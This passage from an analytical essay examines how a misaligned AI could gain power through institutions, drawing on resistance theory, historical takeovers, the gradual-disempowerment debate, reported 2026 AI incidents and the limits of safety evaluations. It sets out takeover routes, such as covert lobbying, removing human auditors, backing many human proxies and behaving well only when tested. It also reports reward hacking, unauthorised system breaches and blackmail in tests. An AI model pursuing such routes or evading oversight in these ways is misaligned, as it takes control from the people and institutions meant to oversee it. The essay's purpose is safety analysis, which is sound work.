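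A government could restart departures by ordering some firms to leave. In the last row, ordering out a random 5 per cent would lead nearly all the others to follow, but with 4 per cent, departures would stall at about a tenth of firms. The state can do this without everyone's agreement, but only if it can act without the AI. A ministry that relies on the AI for payroll and legal advice has its own threshold for leaving, as firms do.

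### Noticing the problem and wanting to act

Firms can respond to each other's departures only if they know about them, and people often hide what they think. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike a government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, so a hated regime can seem secure until a small shock brings it down. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had privately doubted that it would succeed.

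An AI's support could collapse just as suddenly, which is a reason to think its power could be taken back. But Kuran's explanation requires that many people secretly want change. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, observes that the theory of consent works best when there is an obvious oppressor, and that workers can benefit from a system that also exploits them. An AI that paid wages on time and kept prices low might give people little reason to object. La Boétie had a similar worry about human benefactors, that people get used to obeying someone who has protected them and promote him from a position where he was doing good to one where he can do harm.

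Martin adds that people's ability to withdraw support depends partly on technology. A community that can feed and house itself can hold out for longer, and telephones help resisters more than television does because people can use them to talk to each other. A country that kept some staff trained to run payroll and logistics without the AI could also hold out for longer. The organisations that Sharp relies on would also need to be independent of the AI, because a union that used it to keep its membership list and send its messages would need the AI's help to organise a strike against it.

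### Where force entered the historical cases

People have gained control of whole countries from positions in companies and governments. The best-known examples all involved force, but at different stages.

The East India Company began in 1600 as a London trading company with a royal charter. It traded in India largely with the permission of local rulers, though it also had forts and soldiers, and in the 1680s it fought the Mughal Empire and lost. Its conquest of Bengal began with the Battle of Plassey in 1757, when Robert Clive's roughly 3,000 troops beat a much larger army after one of that army's commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back. The plot was a large part of why Clive won, but it would have achieved little without his troops.

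In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Formally this was an ordinary institutional grant, but the Company's army had defeated the emperor and his allies at Buxar the year before. By the early 1800s the Company had an army of about 200,000 men.

The Company eventually lost its power. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year the British Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown. Parliament could take back the authority it had given the Company, but the people the Company had ruled stayed under British control.

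Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany by lawful appointment on 30 January 1933. By then the Nazi party's stormtroopers had been attacking opponents in the streets for years. The new government gave Hermann Göring control of the Prussian police, and in February he enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from Nazi and nationalist paramilitary groups. After the Reichstag fire, the police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote, and the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad.

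In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants refused his orders, workers held a general strike, and the putsch collapsed within days. Kapp had little recognition, whereas Hitler held a lawful office, which gave officials a reason to obey him. A general strike against Hitler would also have been much harder to organise because about six million people were unemployed. Hitler still needed force, but institutional power gave him control of the police and made resistance harder.

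Hume argued that a group that owns a lot of property but has no formal share in government can remain without power for centuries, because the public sees no reason for it to rule. Once the constitution gives it even a small share, it can gradually stretch its authority to match its wealth, as Hume thought the House of Commons had done. By this reasoning, an AI with a minor official role in a ministry could be better placed to gain power than a much richer AI with no official role. Hume's short account leaves out the civil war of the 1640s, in which Parliament's army defeated the king.

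These examples undermine the claim that history already provides a model of a takeover without force, though they do not prove that every takeover needs it.

### Rulers who need fewer people

The soldiers and police in these cases could have refused. La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* describes how a tyrant keeps such people loyal. Five or six favourites profit from him directly, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until millions have something to lose if he falls. But this loyalty is unreliable, and La Boétie says guards killed more Roman emperors than they saved.

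Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse, which spreads power through society. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence. If AI systems did all these jobs and were loyal to one person, refusal would lose its effect. A strike would not stop an economy that machines could run, and the new ruler could later replace even the people who had supported the coup.

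Forethought focuses mainly on human plotters, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, but it also considers the possibility that their AI only appears loyal. The coup might then succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the plotters. A misaligned AI might therefore not need to replace soldiers and officials itself, because an ambitious human might do it first.

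The argument requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1, but the robots would first have to be able to do the work. Replacing office staff would not be enough, because the people who repaired the power lines and served in the army could still refuse.

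Governments could also keep some of the old protection by buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup, as Forethought recommends. This would help against a single disloyal model, though less if the suppliers' models shared the same fault.

Hume's premise that force is on the side of the governed depends on people carrying the weapons and doing the work. If automation were complete, machines would do both, and people could withdraw their recognition without necessarily removing whoever held power.

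### A complete takeover or a stage

An AI that owns no weapons can still benefit from force supplied by the state. In Martin's example, the police would evict workers who left a factory and started production on somebody else's land. The police would also evict protesters who occupied the data centre of an AI's company.

Searle thinks that a government must have a near monopoly on armed violence to maintain institutions such as money and property. Tagliafico, in *The Paradox of Government*, examines the resulting circularity, in which the government's power depends on acceptance but acceptance lasts only while the government can threaten force. She also asks how many people must accept a government for it to exist. In Libya's civil war of 2011, two rival governments each had supporters, and it is not obvious what percentage of support would have made either one the real government. People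 trying to remove an AI could face a similar problem if some courts and police forces still honoured its contracts and others did not.

If people still controlled all the soldiers and police, a determined government could gradually replace an AI that ran half the economy. It could train staff, support rival suppliers and move one sector at a time, at a much lower cost than 30 days of output. The AI could lobby against the programme, buy up the rivals or sue them, but a new law could override a contract or a court ruling, and the police could enforce it. To keep its position for good, the AI would have to ensure that the people or machines that use force would not act against it. It could do this without owning a weapon if police chiefs and generals followed its advice.

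A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what a very persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed people to run civilisation. Another replies that it would use the peaceful period to convince everyone that AI was safe and to speed up the deployment of robots that could work without people, and would then take over.

The main exception is a society in which people keep control of the police and army but can never agree to use them against the AI. If they could take power back only by acting together, and had no way to coordinate, they would arguably have lost the ability to change course even though no one had threatened them. But a small shock can suddenly break the deadlock, as in the revolutions Kuran describes, so the AI could not count on it lasting.

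Gaining power without force is therefore better understood as a stage of a takeover than as a complete one. The takeover is complete when the AI controls enough of the force in a society, through machines or people who take its orders, to stop people from removing it. Until then, people can still take its power back, though this may become much harder as they come to depend on the AI.

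## Would institutions resist capture or absorb it?

People who still control the police and the army can remove an AI that has gained power through institutions, but they have to notice the problem and act before removal becomes too difficult. An institution *resists* capture when the people in and around it see an outsider gaining control and stop it. It *absorbs* an AI when its staff hand over one useful task after another, until the AI makes the important decisions without having had to fight for them. For example, a bank resists when it closes a suspicious account, but it absorbs an AI when it lets a model decide which accounts are suspicious and later lays off the people who used to decide.

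The same society could both resist capture and absorb it. It might defeat an AI's open bid for power while its firms and ministries came to depend on AI for most of their decisions.

### The efficient market for power

Economists call a market *efficient* when prices already reflect what traders know. If a share is underpriced, traders who notice will buy it and push the price up. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's view that the market for power is mostly efficient too. If there were an easy way to gain influence, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would have learned to block it. Unlike a computer, which can run normally until the moment somebody hacks it, people notice strange events and push back.

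An AI that tried to buy a city council would probably provoke this kind of reaction. The losing candidates would ask who paid for the winners' advertisements, a local newspaper would want the story, and the next council might tighten the rules on donations. None of these people would need to know an AI was involved. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies met similar resistance before anyone had introduced it.

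The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained far more power than their competitors. They may have been lucky to live in unstable times, but the essay argues that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, and that AI may cause one by putting many people out of work. It also argues that luck alone cannot explain the rise of dictators, because ruthless political ambition is common among them but rare in general.

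This last point is weaker than it looks, because although such ambition may be necessary, the people who have it hardly ever succeed. If one person in 10,000 has it, a country of 50 million contains 5,000 such people and at most one dictator.

The essay's plan of backing many people at once would improve the odds. Suppose that each human proxy has a one in a thousand chance of taking power. With 700 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

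1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

But suppose that each proxy also has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the AI. The chance that none of the 700 does is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. With these invented numbers, the plan works only if people who discover one proxy don't look for the others, and the friend argues that they would.

A commenter on the essay suggests that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power, and power may end up more evenly spread. That would require rivals to have AI about as good as the AI they were competing against.

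The bigger weakness of the market argument is that rivals correct only what they gain from correcting. A trader who buys an underpriced share makes money by helping to correct its price. But if an AI wins a contract to draft a ministry's letters, the main loser is another supplier, who will complain about the contract and offer a different AI. Nobody in that dispute has a reason to argue that people should write the letters.

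### Whether AI systems would check one another

A misaligned AI's rivals might include other AI systems. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a single person would have almost no bargaining power if society united against him, but this rarely happens to anyone except serious criminals because people don't collude enough. He sees no reason to think AIs would collude against humans on a large scale, and considers American and Chinese AIs especially unlikely to cooperate. He also expects ownership of AI to be spread widely, since people can already copy strong models cheaply. He concludes that "checks and balances forever" is by far the more likely outcome.

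Checks of this kind require AI systems to behave independently, and a study from November 2026 suggests they may not. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

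Imitation could ruin a system of AI reviewers. Suppose that five reviewers each approve a bad decision one time in ten. If they judge independently, all five approve it once in 100,000 times. If the first still errs one time in ten, but each of the other four follows its mistake 94 per cent of the time, all five approve it with probability

0.1 × 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.08

or about once in 13 times. The 94 per cent comes from a different situation, so this is only an illustration.

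The agents in Vaid's study were teammates, and an AI whose job was to catch cheats might behave differently. Cheating on a task is also very different from helping another AI gain power. But the study shows that agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other without any plan to collude, which Cowen's argument leaves out. An organisation could reduce this danger by not letting reviewers see each other's answers.

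### Slow institutions

Institutions also resist without anyone intending it. Hearings, procurement rules and inertia delay everybody, including a misaligned AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species.

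Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They want society to put far more effort into *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

Some researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Winning over a ministry is even more open-ended than writing a paper, so present models would probably struggle with it too. This protection will weaken if the gap closes.

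Kapoor and colleagues are writing about the pace of change in general, not about an AI trying to gain control. Officials also sometimes adopt AI quickly, as they have in American agencies. Reform could also remove some of the protection that slow adoption provides. For example, Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents drug developers from testing more drugs in computer simulations. A regulator that relied on AI-run simulations might approve good drugs years earlier, but its officials would have fewer chances to catch an AI that misled them.

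### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main account of absorption. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want because people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, and because the systems cannot function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

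| System | How people steer it | Why it needs people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Boycotts, strikes, choosing what to buy | They do the work and spend the wages | Firms produce without workers, who then have less to spend |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need human minds to hold and spread them | AI creates and passes on ideas by itself |
| State | Elections, protest, public consultation | They pay taxes and staff the offices, courts and police | AI supplies the revenue and the staff |

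In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for work is about 60 per cent. Somebody can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it and the buyer has earned money. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all tasks, wages stop being the main way people get a share of what the economy produces.

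Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI even if their managers would prefer to keep people in charge. A company that has people check every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to do without AI later. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might become richer while losing most of their say over what the economy produces, or that AI-run firms might outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

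Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful an ideology could become, but the limit goes away if AI can keep the ideas in circulation. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because it is easy for machines to reproduce.

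The paper argues that a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be more like an oil state than like South Korea or Taiwan. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and can become less responsive to them while buying the loyalty of elites and the army. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers even under authoritarian rule, and the paper treats this as a substantial reason why they later became democracies.

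Many of the paper's claims are hard to test because the situation they describe has not happened yet. Oil states are the closest thing to a test, since their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of citizens' taxes. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so dependence on taxes cannot be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these systems can spread harm as easily as they can correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. If wages collapse, voters can demand that the state share out AI profits, but citizens could then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

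A small model shows what is at stake. Suppose that AI directly costs people a share *d* of their influence over each of the three systems, and that every point they lose in one system costs them *k* points in each of the other two. The total loss *L* in each system is then

*L* = *d* + 2*kL*, so *L* = *d* / (1 − 2*k*)

If the direct loss is 20 per cent, the result depends heavily on *k*.

| Link between systems (*k*) | Total loss in each system |
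|---|---|
| −0.3 (people use one system to repair another) | 12.5% |
| 0 (no effect) | 20% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k*. Cowen's checks and balances would make it negative, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be positive. Their paper proposes measurements that could help settle this, such as AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, and its part in lobbying.

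### Critics and replies

Cowen's main objection is that AIs will not collude, but the central argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not assume collusion. In their account, humans lose control because firms and officials each act in their own interest. Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. The paper claims only that institutions have broadly given people what they want because they depended on people, and that even terrible regimes tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs.

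Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote a much longer criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and some of the paper's coauthors replied in the comments. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AIs earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Because a small fraction of people own most capital, he expects power to become very concentrated, but among humans.

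Kulveit replied that property and taxes exist only because a state enforces them, so this answer relies more heavily on the state. People can also lose control of money that somebody collects in their name. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

David Duvenaud, also a co-author of the paper, drew a similar comparison in an interview with Wiblin to English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. A commenter on Davidson's post objects that kings, at least, did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to the others. If the commenter is right, the history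 of monarchy is better evidence for a takeover backed by force than for a gradual one.

Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen. Kulveit replies that the person nominally in charge of a large state or company is often more its servant than its master, and that AI systems a ministry installs will serve the ministry. Davidson asks why the leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Another reply is that some leaders might see it coming and accept it, if they could be rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. Leaders also already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones.

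People might be able to deal with the problem when it appears. Davidson argues that a slow process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives them time to study it. Kulveit had answered a similar argument in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* in February 2025. When he says that people may lose economic power, listeners say the state will redistribute income. When he says the state may need its citizens less, they say culture and democracy will protect them, and when he says culture may drift, they point back to the economy or the state. Each answer is sensible, but the economy, the state and culture are all becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

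A commenter on Kulveit's post asks why, in that case, modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Pensioners, for example, do rather well. Another commenter replies that workers care about their parents and children. Pensioners also vote. So people can keep some protection after their labour stops being useful, if somebody with power cares about them or needs their votes. The paper's case would be much stronger if it showed that this protection fails when nearly everyone is in the pensioners' position.

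Davidson guesses that, if developers solve alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He finds the argument for gradual disempowerment most convincing when the AI is somewhat misaligned. Its authors disagree about whether it needs that assumption, but this matters less if a misaligned AI is seeking power. The outcome then depends mainly on how much people have delegated to AI by the time it starts.

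### Byrnes on AI-run firms

In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* (July 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes through the reasons people give for answering no. Some say that the best humans will always be better at business than AIs. Byrnes replies that humans prove that a physical system can have such skills, and that an AI could gather a thousand lifetimes of experience.

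Others expect laws to forbid AI-run companies, but Byrnes thinks firms would easily get round them by letting AI make the decisions and paying a person to sign the papers. A third group expects entrepreneurs to stay in charge and ask AI for advice. Byrnes would like this to be true, but says only one person needs to ask why they should start one great business when they could start 100,000 at once.

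How much that one person matters depends on how fast the businesses grow. Suppose that AI-run firms begin with 0.01 per cent of the economy and grow by 50 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. The two halves are equal after

ln(9,999) / ln(1.5 / 1.03) ≈ 24.5 years

even if every other owner refuses to copy them. If the AI-run firms grow by 10 per cent a year, it takes about 140 years, which is plenty of time to change the law. For now, as Andon Labs' loss-making trials showed, they have no such advantage.

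Byrnes uses the example of an economy of AI-run firms to show how odd it is to assume that people will stay in charge by default. He does not predict such an economy, and thinks AI will more probably wipe out or disempower humanity first.

AI-run firms could still have human owners. Davidson observes that competition gives owners no reason to let an AI keep the profits, because they can let AI run everything and still collect the money. But an owner who no longer understands the business can only sell it or close it. If most owners were in this position, people would own the economy but make few of the decisions in it.

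### How a misaligned AI could use the drift

Absorption does not require an AI with a plan, but it would help an AI that had one. An outsider has to gain a position before misusing it, and rivals may notice the attempt. In a firm or ministry that has already delegated its decisions to an AI, the managers gave the AI its position, so it has no defeated rivals seeking revenge.

An AI in that position could gain a lot of power by slightly strengthening pressures that already exist. The agent from the opening example could pass off its campaign against the audit bill as ordinary industry lobbying. It could also advise its own firm to lay off the last human accountants. This might be good financial advice, but it would also remove the people most likely to ask where the campaign money came from. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems might be better than people at finding ways to turn influence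 over one system into influence over another. In the model above, a misaligned AI would be trying to raise *k*.

Gradual loss of control and sudden takeover are therefore not really alternatives. Kulveit writes in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that the gradual loss makes coups more likely. A plotter has fewer people to overcome if people have already handed most of the work to AI.

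Competition would limit capture somewhat, because an AI that spends effort on its own goals does its job slightly worse, and customers may switch to one that doesn't. But an AI that pursued its own goals in only a few important decisions would be as hard to catch as one that slanted an occasional briefing note.

### Two incidents in 2026

A case from 2026 shows how quickly institutions react to misbehaving AI. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders during Anthropic's testing or internal use. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times reported the case in October. The police had marked the tip as spam, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

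In the second, more serious case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules.

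Both cases support the view that institutions resist capture. An ordinary spam filter or clerk dealt with the tip without knowing that an AI had written it, and the officials reacted strongly once they heard. A delay of two or three months would also be short compared with a campaign like the one in the opening example, which took two years to reach the audit bill.

But neither agent was trying to gain influence, and both were working for developers that could search their own records. A company that bought an AI to run its accounts might have no such records, or no reason to look. We also know about delays only in cases that somebody eventually found. And we can't infer much from outrage over a breach about how officials would respond to an AI that was doing useful work, which would give them less to object to.

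### The argument over handing decisions to AI

The June 2026 poll on AI personhood suggests that most American voters would resist an open handover of power to AI. But a voter can want AI to stay under human control and still let an AI choose her investments. The poll measures what people would refuse if asked, while absorption happens through decisions that nobody votes on.

The leaders of AI companies had a similar public argument that November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand decisions to sufficiently advanced AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

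Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (reported in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

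This looks a little like the efficient market for power. Competitors saw an advantage in attacking a rival, and within a day the rival's chief executive had publicly rejected the idea. It also shows that none of the three men wanted to be seen defending a handover. But it is poor evidence of what their companies will do, because all three sell systems that take over work and decisions from people.

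Davidson argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a truly aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This argument is reasonable if people can tell whether an AI is aligned, but a misaligned AI that was good at its job would also benefit from it and would have good reason to encourage it.

Castro points out that Amodei's answer separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now. All the chief executives can reject government by machines while their customers hand over more work and decisions to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that handing over enough eventually leads to machines governing people. Anthropic itself has already handed over a lot of work, since The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September.

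## What sandboxed tests can and cannot measure about institutional influence

Officials and customers may take months to notice that an AI is misbehaving, so developers look for dangerous abilities and habits before they release a model. Much of this work relies on *sandboxed tests*, evaluations in a closed or simulated setting where the AI's actions cannot affect the outside world. A good test has a bounded task and a score that people agree on.

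Hacking is well suited to sandboxed tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, researchers hide a piece of data (the flag) in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. The exercise ends when the model produces the flag or runs out of time. Anyone can check the answer, and the network has no real customers. Biology questions are simpler still, because an expert can write the answers in advance and the test involves no lab work.

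Such a test is much harder to write for the agent that wanted to defeat an audit bill. The task has no natural end, since the bill's supporters can try again next year. The bill may also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a sandbox cannot contain a real legislature.

### Why influence is harder to test

A simulated network stays as the researchers built it, but real people respond to what an AI does. A newspaper investigates, a competitor complains, and an official who felt misled last month asks for a second opinion. Researchers can script opponents, but the result then depends on how capable they make them. In the earlier referendum example, the AI gained half as many votes when an equally good rival chatbot reached half of the same voters, so a test without the rival would have made the AI look twice as influential.

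Influence campaigns can also take too long to test in real time. The campaign against the audit bill took two years, and researchers who began a test of that length in December 2024 would now be finishing a study of a model that hardly anyone still uses. A simulation can compress a year of vending-machine sales into a much shorter run because its designers can write down how sales depend on price and weather, but nobody has a comparable formula for how a lobbyist gains a committee clerk's trust.

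Even with unlimited time, researchers would struggle to agree on a score. Suppose, as before, that lobbying raises the chance of defeating a bill from 50 to 51 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

bills with the lobbying and another 39,000 without it. The US Congress sees fewer than 20,000 bills in a typical two-year term. An effect can therefore be well worth paying for and still be far too small to measure.

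Researchers can avoid testing on real legislatures by having a second model play the official. OpenAI used a similar test, MakeMePay, in which one model acted as a con artist and tried to talk another out of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 did well by asking for only two or three dollars. But a model playing a bank regulator has no career to protect and no colleagues to consult, and it may be too agreeable because developers train chatbots to be helpful. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation found that Gemini behaved differently with simulated people than with real ones. Testers could compare simulated officials' decisions with real past decisions, though those decisions may be in the model's training data.

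Realistic trials can also harm the public. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. The forum's members found out only afterwards, and the researchers decided not to publish following the outcry. A successful trial on a real ministry could be worse, because it might change a rule that applies to everybody.

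Finally, a model may realise that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did with its simulated vending machine. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that this awareness only partly undermines its checks for misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. He seems right, since a misaligned model has the most reason to behave differently when researchers are watching, and might act on its goals only when it was confident that nobody was testing it.

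Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so mistaking reality for a test cannot fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

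### What current tests cover

Persuasion is the best-measured part of institutional influence, but the experiments described earlier did not test loyalty that lasts for years or involve officials who had something to lose.

Games measure negotiation and business skill. In 2022 Meta entered its AI Cicero in an online league of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players make private deals and then all move at once. Over 40 games, Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once. Its opponents were real people, so the test avoided the problem of simulated officials. But the game had fixed rules and no lasting consequences, whereas a company losing a political argument can lobby to change the rules. The simulated businesses described earlier have a similar limit, since a model can't improve its position by getting the city to ban its competitors.

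A third kind of test is meant to detect motives. In *SysAdmin*, researchers checked whether models took more control of a server than their task required. In Anthropic's *automated behavioural auditor*, one model sets up situations from short instructions and talks to the model under test, and a judge model checks the transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic also has a small-scale test for pro-AI bias in news, listed in the appendices of its 2025 pilot risk report. That test is relevant to slanted briefings, but a model could be even-handed about AI news and still slant a briefing on a bill that affected it.

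Other audits come closer to the routes an AI might take through institutions. Anthropic has published case studies in which models act on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker or shaping an evaluation. It argues that concrete cases help developers measure a threat that was previously abstract. Once researchers have seen an agent coach a person to act on its behalf, they can look for the same behaviour in other models.

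Sandboxed tests are a good way to find failures, but they don't show how often those failures would happen outside the test scenarios. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on an older test in which models resorted to blackmail. The improvement may be general, or it may be mostly limited to situations that resemble the test.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, released in 2023 by Alexander Pan and colleagues, was the first large attempt to score power-seeking in social situations. It contains 134 text adventure games with over half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes for things like deception, harm to others and gains in power, so a player's choices produced a score for each. Agents trained to collect as many points as possible tended to behave worse, although the researchers could make them behave better by changing their instructions or training.

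MACHIAVELLI showed that researchers could score such behaviour cheaply and on a large scale. But the player chose from a short menu, and the story's author had already decided where each choice led. The game therefore contained only the routes to power that its author had thought of, while an agent acting in a real economy could find others. Current models can also plan, use tools and run for days, which the benchmark did not test.

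Each of these tests measures only part of the process by which an AI might gain power through institutions. None covers the whole process, from the AI's first earnings to a minister's decision, so nobody knows whether a model that does well on each part could combine them.

### How companies and the EU treat persuasion

In late 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its safety framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It scored models from "low" to "critical" on each. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion when the company stopped evaluating it specifically. Under the old rules, a model that scored "high", the next level up, could not have been released unless safeguards lowered the risk.

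OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that dropped persuasion, tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm could not have happened in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

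The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A second list covers risks that need more research, such as models surviving and acquiring resources by themselves. Persuasion is on neither list, though the second list's entry on long-range autonomy mentions that a model might need to trick people.

OpenAI says it handles persuasion by other means. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits manipulating political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

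These measures are reasonable against a customer who wants to flood an election with propaganda, but they help less against a misaligned AI. A ban on lobbying binds the customer, who may not know that the AI is lobbying. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, but a misaligned model doesn't behave that way.

The criteria also fit weapons better than institutions. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI that took control of a government without hurting anyone or damaging the economy would not meet this definition. Because the criteria require a measurable ability, they also exclude even serious risks that nobody knows how to test.

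thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls an approach that defends only against moves somebody can lay out in detail "doomed", and thinks persuasion should have stayed. OpenAI has a fair answer, which is that a threshold without a valid test is a guess, and a guess is a poor reason to stop a release. But that is an argument for more research, and OpenAI had a research list on which it could have put persuasion.

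Google DeepMind, by contrast, added *harmful manipulation* to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model is capable enough that people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months earlier, also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. Its definition covers attempts to influence large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code, so OpenAI has agreed to assess harmful manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks that risk.

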